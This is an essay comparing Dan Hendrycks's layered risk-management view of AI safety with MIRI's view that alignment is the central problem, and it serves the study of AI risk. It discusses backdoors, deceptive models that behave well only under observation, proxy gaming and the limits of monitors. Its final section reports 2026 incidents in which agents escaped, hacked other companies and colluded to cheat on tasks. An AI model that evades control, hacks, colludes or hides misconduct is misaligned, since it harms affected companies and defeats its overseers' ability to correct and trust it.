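# Dan Hendrycks's view of AI safety as layered, continuing risk management

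## Where the view comes from and the terms it uses

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), holds that no single technique will make advanced artificial intelligence safe. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to a research workshop in February 2023, Hendrycks (2023) advised technical researchers against looking for an "airtight silver bullet" or a "monolithic solution" to the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. He wanted them to follow several lines of safety research at once, each of which removes some of the risk. He said he was suspicious of any talk of "solving" the dangers because they touch so many parts of society. In this report, "the layered view" refers to this position.

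Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hold the opposing position, the central-problem view. They think that making a superhuman AI's own goals safe is a precondition for everything else, and that if developers fail at it, the monitors, rules and backup systems around the AI will fail too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses a similar label, the "unitary model of AI safety", for attempts to find one extremely dependable technique. The central-problem view differs because a precondition need not be sufficient, so someone can hold it while thinking that plenty of other work is also necessary.

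Hendrycks earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and became known for the GELU activation function, a component of GPT and other neural networks, and for MMLU, a widely used test of language models. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit. According to its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it does safety research, helps train and equip other safety researchers, and campaigns for safety standards.

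### How the view took shape

The first of the main texts is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research roadmap that Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. It sorted the field into four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying them (monitoring), steering machine learning systems (alignment), and reducing hazards in the setting where people deploy those systems (systemic safety). Alignment is only one of the four, though some researchers treat it as the whole subject. Systemic safety was still a modest category, covering machine learning tools for cybersecurity and for better decisions by institutions. The four authors called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, but mostly left it aside because they were writing for engineers.

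In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out a research programme called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted safety researchers to work like the rest of machine learning, on small, measurable problems and with a portfolio of priorities. They also counted incentives, safety culture and working procedures as part of the problem. They meant the programme to complement existing approaches, so the layered view applied to the research community as well as to AI systems.

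The programme specified that safety work should not make models more capable in general. Hendrycks explained in the 2023 talk that a researcher can train a model on ten times more data, see its safety score rise, and publish a paper on improved safety when the model has only become smarter. A smarter model may be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* page still rules out research that improves safety only by improving a model's underlying capabilities.

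*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the fullest early treatment of the vocabulary of risk. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika complained that writing on AI x-risk lacked a grounded discussion of risk, and they borrowed one from safety engineering, the discipline used to make chemical plants and aircraft safe. They also considerably widened the systemic side to include what they called systemic factors, the conditions around a technology that affect its safety indirectly, such as its builders' attitudes, the safety team's budget and headcount, competitive pressure, and rules and regulations. In an appendix, they contrasted their own question, how a piece of work can steer AI development in a safer direction, with the rival question "how can this safety mechanism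 make strong AI completely safe?"

After the 2023 talk, Hendrycks put the same idea in print in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a co-written paper that contrasts a "monolithic airtight solution" with a variety of safety measures. The longest statement of the view is in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which its website dates to 2024. There Hendrycks asks people to talk about making AI safer instead of "solving the alignment problem", just as engineers talk about improving capabilities and never about "solving the intelligence problem". He also suggests a target of keeping the chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century.

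His policy demands have hardened since. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Hendrycks, who had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before the event, called that November for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years. He paired the pause, which may sound like the single decisive remedy he had warned against, with a layered list of things for the companies to do in the meantime: make models more reliable and secure, close the loopholes that let users or saboteurs misdirect them, and help to patch critical infrastructure.

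### The risk equation

Three definitions carry most of the weight. For Hendrycks and Mazeika, a hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with hazards, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to the damage. For the risk from any given hazard they write:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the hazard is. The main example is a chemical leak from an industrial plant. The owners can use less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard. They can build the plant far from towns, which reduces exposure, or give the workers protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability. None of these measures makes a leak harmless, so an owner who has taken one still has reason to take the others.

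Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and state that the "×" merely indicates interaction. There is no unit of exposure, and nobody has measured the three quantities for an AI system and multiplied them. The sign means that each factor matters only when the others are present. In the textbook, Hendrycks gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard but poses no risk if no one goes in the water.

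The textbook also has a longer version, which splits the hazard into the probability of an accident and its severity, and then adds up the results over every hazardous event h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum matters for the argument with MIRI because reducing one factor to zero for a hazard removes the risk from that hazard but not from the others.

Both texts extend the equation by dividing by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover after an accident:

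Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

For most accidents, dividing by the ability to cope changes the risk only slightly. A person who slips on a wet floor, for example, is better off near a good hospital. The division matters far more for the worst AI accidents because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, if people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero. They conclude that the risk of such an event is unlimited. That is a fair way to express alarm, but with a divisor of zero the equation can't be used to compare safeguards, since even halving the exposure leaves the answer unchanged. For permanent catastrophes they therefore use a simpler quantity, the probability that the failure happens at all.

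### Four areas of research

Hendrycks and Mazeika then assign the four research areas of the 2021 roadmap to the terms of the equation.

Robustness lowers vulnerability. A robust system keeps working when conditions are unusual or when someone is trying to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of a stop sign, which seems simple but can be hard for a self-driving car to interpret when it is printed on a T-shirt or when a traffic officer is holding it upside down.

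Monitoring lowers exposure by finding hazards early enough for people to avoid them. It can look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, a building's face-recognition system might work perfectly for years and then admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Monitoring reduces exposure less directly than the equation suggests, because an alarm reduces contact with a hazard only if a person or an automatic fallback acts on it. The 2021 roadmap therefore recommends detectors with few false alarms, so that operators do not learn to ignore the alarms.

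Alignment makes the model itself less hazardous by reducing dishonesty, harmful goals and any tendency to seek power. The textbook replaces this heading with "control", which covers similar topics with more emphasis on limiting what an AI can do.

Systemic safety works on all three terms, from outside the model. For example, better information security makes it harder for a malicious group to get hold of an autonomous weapon.

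The areas overlap in practice, as proxy gaming shows. Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they give a system a measurable substitute, or proxy, and the system may score well on it without doing what they intended. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. According to the textbook, engineers can address every term in the risk equation. They can watch for odd behaviour to catch the gaming early (exposure), limit the system's power so that its mistakes do less harm (hazard), or build a more accurate proxy that is harder to exploit (vulnerability), and they can also rely on the system less.

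Hendrycks does not give the four areas equal weight, and the 2023 talk shows this more clearly than the papers do. In the talk, he described alignment as making a model inherently less hazardous, so that if the control techniques around it fail, "it still is ultimately safe". Answering a question, he agreed that measures which prevent an accident can be more effective than measures which limit the damage, and he placed alignment among the preventive ones. That is a real concession to the view that alignment is the central problem. But he still wanted all of the measures, and he personally thought the dominant factor would be competitive pressure among the organisations that build AI. He said this was perhaps why he had put systemic safety first.

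### Layers and holes

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* credits to the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

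Both the textbook and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) use infectious disease as an everyday example. A person who wants to avoid a virus can get vaccinated, wear a mask, wash their hands and stay away from crowds. Each measure has holes. The vaccine may not work against a new variant, the mask may fit badly, and even a careful person has to buy groceries. But the person falls ill only if the virus gets past every measure on the same occasion. They can improve their odds by adding a slice or by shrinking the holes in an existing one, for instance with a better mask.

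The textbook applies the picture to abilities that a new AI model's designers did not expect it to have. A developer could scale up in small steps, using perhaps three times the computing power of the last training run instead of ten times, so that each model has fewer surprises to handle. It could then test the model for dangerous abilities, release it to a few users first, and keep watching for unusual behaviour after release.

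Hendrycks does not rely heavily on the Swiss cheese model. In the talk he called it a "nice simplification" with some flaws, and the textbook reports that safety engineers now largely regard models of this type as too simple and out of date. These models assume that accidents happen through a chain of failures, one part after another, but some accidents happen differently. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every component did what its designers intended. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown and switch off the braking thrusters. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt triggered the sensors as a landing would, and the software cut the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. Because no part had failed, adding up the weaknesses of each part would have given no warning.

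*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random. It argues that risk depends on how a system is put together, and that the best remedy is often a design in which the hazard never arises. Hendrycks draws much the same lesson in the textbook with an everyday example. If guests keep spilling their drinks at a crowded party, the organiser can ask those who spilled drinks last year to be more careful, or can book a bigger room to reduce the crowding.

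## The case for many imperfect safeguards

Hendrycks wants many safeguards mainly because nobody can foresee every way advanced AI will go wrong. He takes this idea from the study of complex systems, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone. He explains that a watch is complicated but not complex, because a watchmaker can understand the whole mechanism and predict what it will do. Neural networks, the companies that train them and the societies that use them are all complex.

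### Failures that nobody can work out in advance

Studying the structure of a complex system does not reveal all the ways it can fail. Drug researchers know a great deal of biochemistry but still need clinical trials, because they cannot predict every interaction between a new drug, the body's organs and a patient's other medicines. Making a system larger can also change its behavior unexpectedly. In one study that Hendrycks describes, models above a certain size abruptly began to game their proxy, so that their measured reward rose steeply while their performance at what people wanted fell.

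Failures often have no root cause. Suppose a system ranks advertisements by clicks. The top advertisement gets extra clicks because of its position. If the system underestimates this effect, it may keep a mediocre advertisement in first place, where it keeps getting the clicks that seem to justify its rank. If the system overestimates the effect, it may shuffle the list endlessly. Both problems come from the loop between the ranking and the clicks, so replacing a faulty part would not help.

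Complex systems that work have usually grown out of simpler ones that worked. Most large companies, for example, began with a few people and an idea. Hendrycks therefore wants developers to make small AI systems safe and then scale them up cautiously. He adds that a safe small system may become unsafe as it grows, which somewhat weakens the advice. In a model answer to a review question, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a page on the textbook's website, claims only that scaling up a safe system is more likely to work than building a large one from scratch. Developers would still have to repeat their safety tests at every size.

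In the Pragmatic AI Safety programme, Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that preventing failure in a complex system is not a maths problem. Thinking very hard about a design until it seems to have no holes is unlikely to remove them all. In the textbook, Hendrycks calls AI safety a wicked problem, and the review questions distinguish this from two other kinds of problem. A school timetable is a puzzle, because the planner has all the information at the start. A refrigerator that won't cool is an ordinary problem, because someone has to investigate but will know when they have fixed it. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, because it has many causes and its remedies are only better or worse, never simply right. The remedies also have side effects. When one university banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their reusable ones bought sugary drinks instead. In the chapter's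 *Conclusion*, Hendrycks infers that AI safety will probably need continuing, coordinated work and strategies that can change with circumstances.

The label "wicked problem" fits AI safety as a whole better than it fits some of its parts. Competition between AI companies is clearly a wicked problem. Finding out whether a particular model is deceiving its developers seems more like repairing the broken refrigerator, because there is an answer, though it may be hard to find. A wicked problem can contain an ordinary problem that someone has to solve first. Complexity therefore means that solving one part would not be enough, but one part may still be decisive. Learning by trial and error also requires that people survive the errors, and MIRI's researchers doubt that they would.

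### Nines of reliability

Since the risk will never be zero, Hendrycks needs a way to express how far it has fallen. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines of reliability", following the mathematician Terence Tao. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log10(1 − p)

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines of reliability, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. The third nine makes failures ten times rarer, though it raises the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

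If a catastrophe could happen in any year, the risk compounds over time. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. With a 0.1% risk each year, it is about 90%.

| Risk per year | Nines | Average time before catastrophe | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10 years | 0.003% |
| 1% | 2 | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% |
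| 0.01% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% |
| 0.0001% | 6 | 1,000,000 years | 99.99% |

The last row roughly matches Hendrycks's target of less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century. Reaching that target from a 1% yearly risk would take four more nines. The work would have to continue even then, because a safe year does not lower the next year's risk and developers keep releasing new systems.

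For most hazards, some level of reliability is good enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this is not true of existential risks, which must not happen even once. In their simple model, each extra nine of reliability makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, so they see no steeply diminishing returns. But returns do diminish steeply if they are measured by the chance of surviving this century. Going from two nines to three raises that chance by 53 percentage points, the next nine adds about 9, and the one after that adds less than 1. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has less reason to keep adding nines than someone who counts the distant future. The model also assumes the same risk every year. If most of the danger falls in the few decades when very capable systems first appear, society would still need many nines in that period, but the case for working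 on them forever would be weaker.

Hendrycks's main way of getting more nines of reliability is to add layers of safeguards. He suggests that one more layer can often remove about 90% of the remaining risk. For example, developers could train a model to refuse harmful requests, give it an artificial conscience that steers it away from harmful actions, and have other AI systems monitor it for misconduct. If each layer misses one failure in ten, all three together miss one in a thousand, so three mediocre safeguards give three nines. This is probably the most attractive feature of the layered view, but the 90% is a rule of thumb, and the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently.

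Commercial aviation shows that very high reliability is possible. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that about one flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, a reliability of over 99.99999%. But it took 50 years for deaths per distance travelled to fall roughly a hundredfold, and Barak doubts that AI developers have that long. They also lack a single outcome to count, such as whether a plane landed safely.

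### Conditions around the technology

The risk also depends on systemic factors, which are conditions outside the AI system. No one can show that a particular tonne of carbon dioxide caused a particular hurricane, yet emissions make hurricanes more frequent and more severe. Hendrycks thinks pressure on AI companies can similarly make many different accidents a little more likely.

One systemic factor is safety culture, meaning how seriously people in an organisation take safety and how far they act on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who calls it "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Competition is another factor, because a company that stops to test its model falls behind one that does not, so the least careful company can determine how fast the others move.

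Safety features also cost money. A company that wants to understand its models better has to spend staff time and computing power that it could have used to build stronger ones. Its product may also be released later and perform worse. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper can therefore reduce risk even if the safeguard works no better, because more companies will use it. Starting safety work early also helps. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

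The Swiss cheese model does not represent these factors well, because a factor such as competition can weaken every layer of protection at once. This is the main reason Hendrycks moves on to theories about whole organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems that are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Extra safeguards can even make matters worse by adding complexity. For example, two monitoring systems may give operators contradictory instructions, leaving them unsure which to believe. This complicates the advice to add layers, and Hendrycks accepts that some safety features are counterproductive.

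Other researchers have pointed to air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which operate hazardous technology with few accidents. Their staff study near misses and can raise an alarm whatever their rank. But Hendrycks notes that these organisations understand their technology almost completely and have hardly changed their processes for decades. AI companies can copy the habits but lack those advantages.

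Leveson's theory, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. Each level of a system, from government down to workers and machines, has to keep the level below within safe limits. These limits tend to weaken over time. An employee skips a check, nothing bad happens, and soon the check seems unnecessary. Hendrycks gives an example in which no single step looks catastrophic. Competition leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks a powerful model, and a malicious group uses it to make a deadly pathogen. A filter on the model's answers would do little about the reduced security spending or the leak.

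The textbook's chapter on governance covers the upper levels of control. A company can be set up as a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, which lets it pursue public benefits as well as profit, and its bylaws can let its board veto the release of a model. National governments can set standards, make companies liable for harm, tax them or take AI into public ownership. International agreements can cover competition between countries, which no single government can control. Compute governance means controlling the computing hardware that developers need. Hendrycks considers hardware the easiest input to govern because chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold.

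### Backups and weak links

Hendrycks combines safeguards in two ways that have opposite implications. In defense in depth, the safeguards back each other up, so only one has to work to prevent a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is the product of their chances of failure. The risk equation is similar, since the risk is zero if any factor is zero.

In the Pragmatic AI Safety programme, Hendrycks and Woodside also describe factors that depend on one another. A safe design helps only if companies can afford it, if the company that builds the most powerful system cares enough to use it, and if rivals do not release something dangerous anyway. Here the chances of success multiply. Four conditions that each hold with 90% probability all hold about 66% of the time, assuming independence. If one falls to 10%, the total drops to about 7%, and perfecting the other three would raise it only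 to 10%.

Both arguments favour working on many things, the first because backups mean that no single measure has to work, and the second because neglecting even one dependent factor can ruin the rest. A measure has backups if the others could still prevent the catastrophe when it failed completely. A second monitor is usually a backup for the first. A monitor and a company's willingness to switch off a dangerous model are dependent factors, because detecting the danger achieves nothing if the company won't act. The argument from dependent factors is also compatible with MIRI's view, since alignment could be a factor that nothing else can replace.

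### Spreading the bets

Hendrycks and Woodside advised the research field to diversify, even though individual researchers often do best by specialising. If researchers with similar judgement all choose the area that looks most promising, the whole field ends up betting on one area. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this had already happened with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Safety researchers had concentrated on it because it looked like the likeliest route to general AI, and too few were working on other kinds of deep learning when language models took off. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training language models, which suggests that such forecasts can underrate an area as well as overrate it.

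They compared the field to an investor who spreads money across many assets. An interpretability researcher objected at the time that investors diversify to reduce variance and will accept a lower expected return in exchange. Safety researchers want to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so they have no reason to accept a higher chance of it for less variance.

The objection is right about finance, but there are other reasons to diversify. Suppose ten teams working on one approach have a 50% chance of success. If they split evenly between two approaches, the chances might be 40% for the first and 30% for the second. If either success would prevent the catastrophe and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%. Splitting is better here because the last five teams would add only 10 percentage points to the first approach's chance of success.

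Concentrating people on one approach can be better if the numbers are different. An approach may be useless until many people have developed it, and research is hard to do alone. If five teams would have only a 10% chance of success with the first approach and 5% with the second, splitting up gives about a 15% chance, far below the original 50%. The objector also raised this possibility, and added that people are much more productive in some areas than in others, but still thought a varied portfolio was probably right because trying several approaches shows which of them deserve more people. This argument from the value of information is better than the one from finance, and it supports small trial efforts more clearly than an even split.

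### How the layers would work against deception

Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that an AI system might behave well only while people are watching. They compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when they were being monitored. In the worst case, an AI would cooperate until it was too powerful for people to stop.

They suggest several lines of research that could help:

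- Honesty research compares what a model represents internally as true with what it tells people, and tries to train models that don't lie.
- Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, so that a person can review it or the system can switch to a cautious fallback.
- Trojan detection looks for backdoors, which researchers can plant in a model to practise finding hidden behaviour.
- Cooperative AI aims to build systems that work well with people and with each other, and that might help to restrain a deceptive one.

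None of these safeguards is dependable alone. In a 2022 review of research problems, Hendrycks listed several criticisms of honesty research. Experimenters had goaded models into lying in contrived situations, their tools were fragile, and future models might learn to get around them. Selecting for models that are both powerful and honest might also produce models that seek power without knowing it. Such a model could pass a lie detector, but an anomaly detector might still catch it because it can monitor the model's behavior.

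Barak also expects AI safety to need defense in depth rather than one "magic" insight, and he thinks safeguards take time to put in place. Computer scientists knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking data, in 1996, yet many systems still used it in 2020. But he puts detection ahead of prevention, while Hendrycks leans towards prevention. Barak argues that a terrorist whom a model refuses to help will look for help elsewhere. An attacker needs to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection with every query.

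### Which research counts as safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. This means measuring its effect on both their safety goal and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. Ideally, safety improves and general ability stays the same.

This is why they prefer research on honesty to research on truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by learning more facts, which also makes it more capable, whereas honesty only requires it to say what it believes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a harder case. Hendrycks notes that researchers developed it for safety, but it also made language models better at many tasks. A strict version of the test might have excluded it, even though it helped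 make models less harmful.

Some researchers reply that a well-intentioned team has to advance capabilities to stay ahead of careless rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and they think the effort would do more good in safety research.

The test has a drawback that connects it to the systemic factors. A safeguard that does nothing to make a model more useful passes easily, but competing companies have little commercial reason to adopt it. Training models to avoid gaining power is the clearest example, since it would make them less capable by default. Hendrycks acknowledges the problem and asks which military would want such a model without international coordination.

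## The case that one central problem decides the outcome

MIRI's researchers expect a superhuman AI with harmful goals to look for gaps in the safeguards against it. A virus does not do this, so even a leaky mask helps against it. The researchers also expect safety methods to stop working as AI becomes more capable, and they point out that nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone. The main statements of this case come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods.

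### An adversary that looks for holes

Yudkowsky takes his argument about holes from computer security. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue on MIRI's website, he imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a one in 10^2300 chance of doing so. Someone who tried a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to work one out and enter it.

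An engineer who knows how rarely a safeguard fails by accident therefore knows little about how often it will fail under attack. Yudkowsky adds that any process that searches hard for a particular result can push a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not it is hostile. The boat-racing agent, for example, wasn't hostile, but it scored points by going the wrong way.

Extra layers may not help much against such a search. Suppose a programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key elsewhere on the disk, then encrypts that key too, and repeats this until there are seven keys in seven places. A thief who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add almost no protection. They may even weaken security, since the code that hides one of them could contain a bug that lets the thief in.

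A security expert would have the computer store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only the hashes, which won't work as passwords on the login page.

Yudkowsky still wants backup safeguards, such as keeping outsiders from reading the file in case the hash function has an unknown flaw. He objects to relying on several weak safeguards with no strong one among them. For AI, the strong safeguard would be a system that never searches for ways to harm people. In his view, an AI that would hurt people as soon as it became powerful enough is already trying to hurt them and only lacks the means. He would design a different AI rather than count on blocking every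 way this one might cause harm.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that imperfect security still makes attacks harder, so an adversary is less likely to attack and does less damage. Military and information security teams already use this strategy against powerful opponents, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think it could also apply to a strong AI. They also suggest that if a proxy becomes hard enough to game, an AI may do the task properly because that is the easier way to score well.

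This reply is strongest when the adversary has limited resources and an alternative to attacking. A burglar can try another house, and a model in training can do the task honestly instead of cheating. An AI that expected to gain permanent control from one successful attack would accept much more effort and risk. Making the attack harder might still slow the AI down enough for someone to notice, but that depends on how far its abilities exceed those of the people and machines monitoring it.

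### Methods that stop working

The second argument is that safety methods may work on today's models and then fail on stronger ones. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, calls the moment of failure the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to carry over to many new domains but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not.

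His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for a long time their desires served that end well enough. Then people became much more capable and invented birth control, which let them satisfy those desires without having children. Yudkowsky argues that abilities should carry over to new situations better than goals do. A false belief leads to bad predictions, which give repeated opportunities to correct it. A goal that matches what people want in every training situation but differs elsewhere gets no such correction.

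Soares tests several research proposals against this possibility. One is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers can catch the first one planning to deceive them. Soares compares this to scientists scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and seem to be doing well. Then one primate invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that could show what it was looking at are little help in reading its thoughts about topology. A second system that becomes more capable along with the first may keep up, but then the developers need some reason to trust it.

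Soares was open to a varied portfolio of research. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated attempts at the central problem, he might start to think the odds were good, even if he doubted each attempt. He complained that most of the field was working on other things. His view is closer to Hendrycks's than the usual contrast suggests, because both want many lines of research, though Soares wants more of them aimed at one problem.

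Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied in detail in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks evolution is a weak analogy for AI training, and animal breeding a closer one, because developers can deliberately shape the training. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness, humans would quite likely be friendly across the full current range of human behaviour. He also sees no reason to expect a single large leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training a model as it improves. And he expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

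Christiano's reply works well if an AI's new abilities come from training, because each round is another chance to correct the model. Soares expects many of them to come from elsewhere, just as people get most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. In 2022, both accounts were little more than analogies. Hendrycks and Woodside leaned towards caution. They doubted that a safe system would stay safe as it grew, and they warned that AI might move too fast for methods that rely heavily on human feedback.

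### Only one critical try

Yudkowsky's third argument, which he thinks captures most of the danger, is that an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone once it is capable enough, so its developers have to get the first such system right. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts and perhaps a century. The book compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

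In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that did some vital job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are on course to miss even that low standard. Because he isn't asking for complete safety, Hendrycks's warnings against airtight solutions don't fully answer his argument.

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he argues that people can learn before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of treating the first claim as if it ruled out the second. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, test whether they understand a model's internal workings, and make progress on theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise treat the search for planted backdoors as practice for dealing with an AI that turns on people after a long period of good behaviour.

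Yudkowsky answers that for rehearsals to work, researchers must foresee the problems that will appear in dangerous systems, reproduce them in safe ones, and find remedies that still work in the dangerous ones. Doing all three would be difficult, but partial success would still be useful. If researchers reproduced half the problems, developers would face fewer surprises, though with only one try the other half could be enough to kill everyone.

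Christiano also concedes that the market won't force AI companies to solve alignment until it is too late, because they can build valuable products without solving it. In other fields, engineers usually solve hard problems because their products don't work until they do. Christiano concludes that this difference makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder. Companies may have lessons available that they don't have to act on, which is the kind of failure that Hendrycks's systemic factors describe.

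Christiano has become more alarmed about how soon powerful AI might arrive. In 2022 he guessed there was about a 15% chance of a "singularity", meaning runaway technological change, by 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that Christiano warned on a podcast in November that AI able to do all remote work, or even to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year.

### Necessary but not sufficient

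Some of the claims that Hendrycks and MIRI's researchers defend are compatible. Solving one central problem may be necessary for a good outcome without being sufficient, just as a ship needs a sound hull to cross an ocean but also needs fuel and a competent crew. An argument that solving the problem isn't enough therefore doesn't show that it can be left unsolved.

Hendrycks's arguments mostly show that alignment is not sufficient. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that even if researchers solved alignment and every superpower agreed not to build destructive AI, a single malicious person could still use AI to cause harm on a massive scale. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants would not protect against a user who wants to cause a pandemic, and stealing a powerful model might only require copying a file.

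MIRI argues that alignment is necessary, and Soares says that solving his central problem is "necessary but not sufficient". He also endorses work on the other problems. Both sides can therefore be right, and the many dangers on Hendrycks's list are not evidence against MIRI's argument.

Hendrycks disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether other safeguards can make up for bad goals. On the layered view, an AI with somewhat harmful goals might do little damage if people limit its access, watch it closely and switch it off when it misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares think these safeguards work only up to some level of ability. Hendrycks is surely right about models that can't yet plan their way around a monitor. But he needs to explain what would stop a model that can outthink everyone trying to contain it, and his texts contain no tested answer.

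Alignment is necessary for survival only if somebody builds superhuman AI. People who think alignment is necessary, and that nobody will achieve it in time, can still try to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

### MIRI's turn to politics

MIRI now does this, though its leaders once thought it hopeless. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the world couldn't simply decide not to build general AI, because suitable chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. Soares thought global coordination was unachievable and that officials wouldn't be able to tell real solutions from bad ones. He also guessed that the most relevant theoretical research would take a century at its recent pace.

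The following year MIRI changed its strategy, and its first objective since then has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI explained in its 2024 strategy update that policymakers and others were discussing the risk of extinction more often and more sensibly, which offered a "glimmer of hope". It does not expect technical research to produce a solution in time without a halt.

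MIRI's position had changed little by May 2026, when it wrote that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, 2026). Its governance researchers had compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. The researchers also drafted a sample treaty that governments might use to postpone superintelligence for decades.

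A halt would need its own layers of safeguards. Governments would have to track chips, inspect data centres and deter cheating, and none of these measures would be perfect. MIRI is in effect applying defense in depth to people, whose abilities it understands much better than those of a superhuman AI.

### What the 2026 incidents taught

The events of 2026 partly test whether people can learn from failures in time. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often using software and the internet. Most of the cases were from May or June.

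Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recount the worst events of that summer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, chose leaders, and put pressure on one another.

These incidents partly support Hendrycks and Christiano, because agents showed dangerous behaviour before they could do irreversible harm, so people survived and could investigate. In 2022 Soares did not expect researchers to get much more advance evidence than they already had, but they have since had a great deal. The incidents also give some support to Soares's warning that important changes might come from outside the training process, since agents that choose leaders and influence each other are developing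 something like a culture.

The published cases are also, by definition, ones that somebody noticed. They can't show how often an agent misbehaved and successfully hid it.

The slow disclosure is less comforting than the survival. Yudkowsky and colleagues say OpenAI did not begin to disclose the hacking properly until the end of July, and that an outside investigation in August found things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. That fuller account came about three months after the first escapes.

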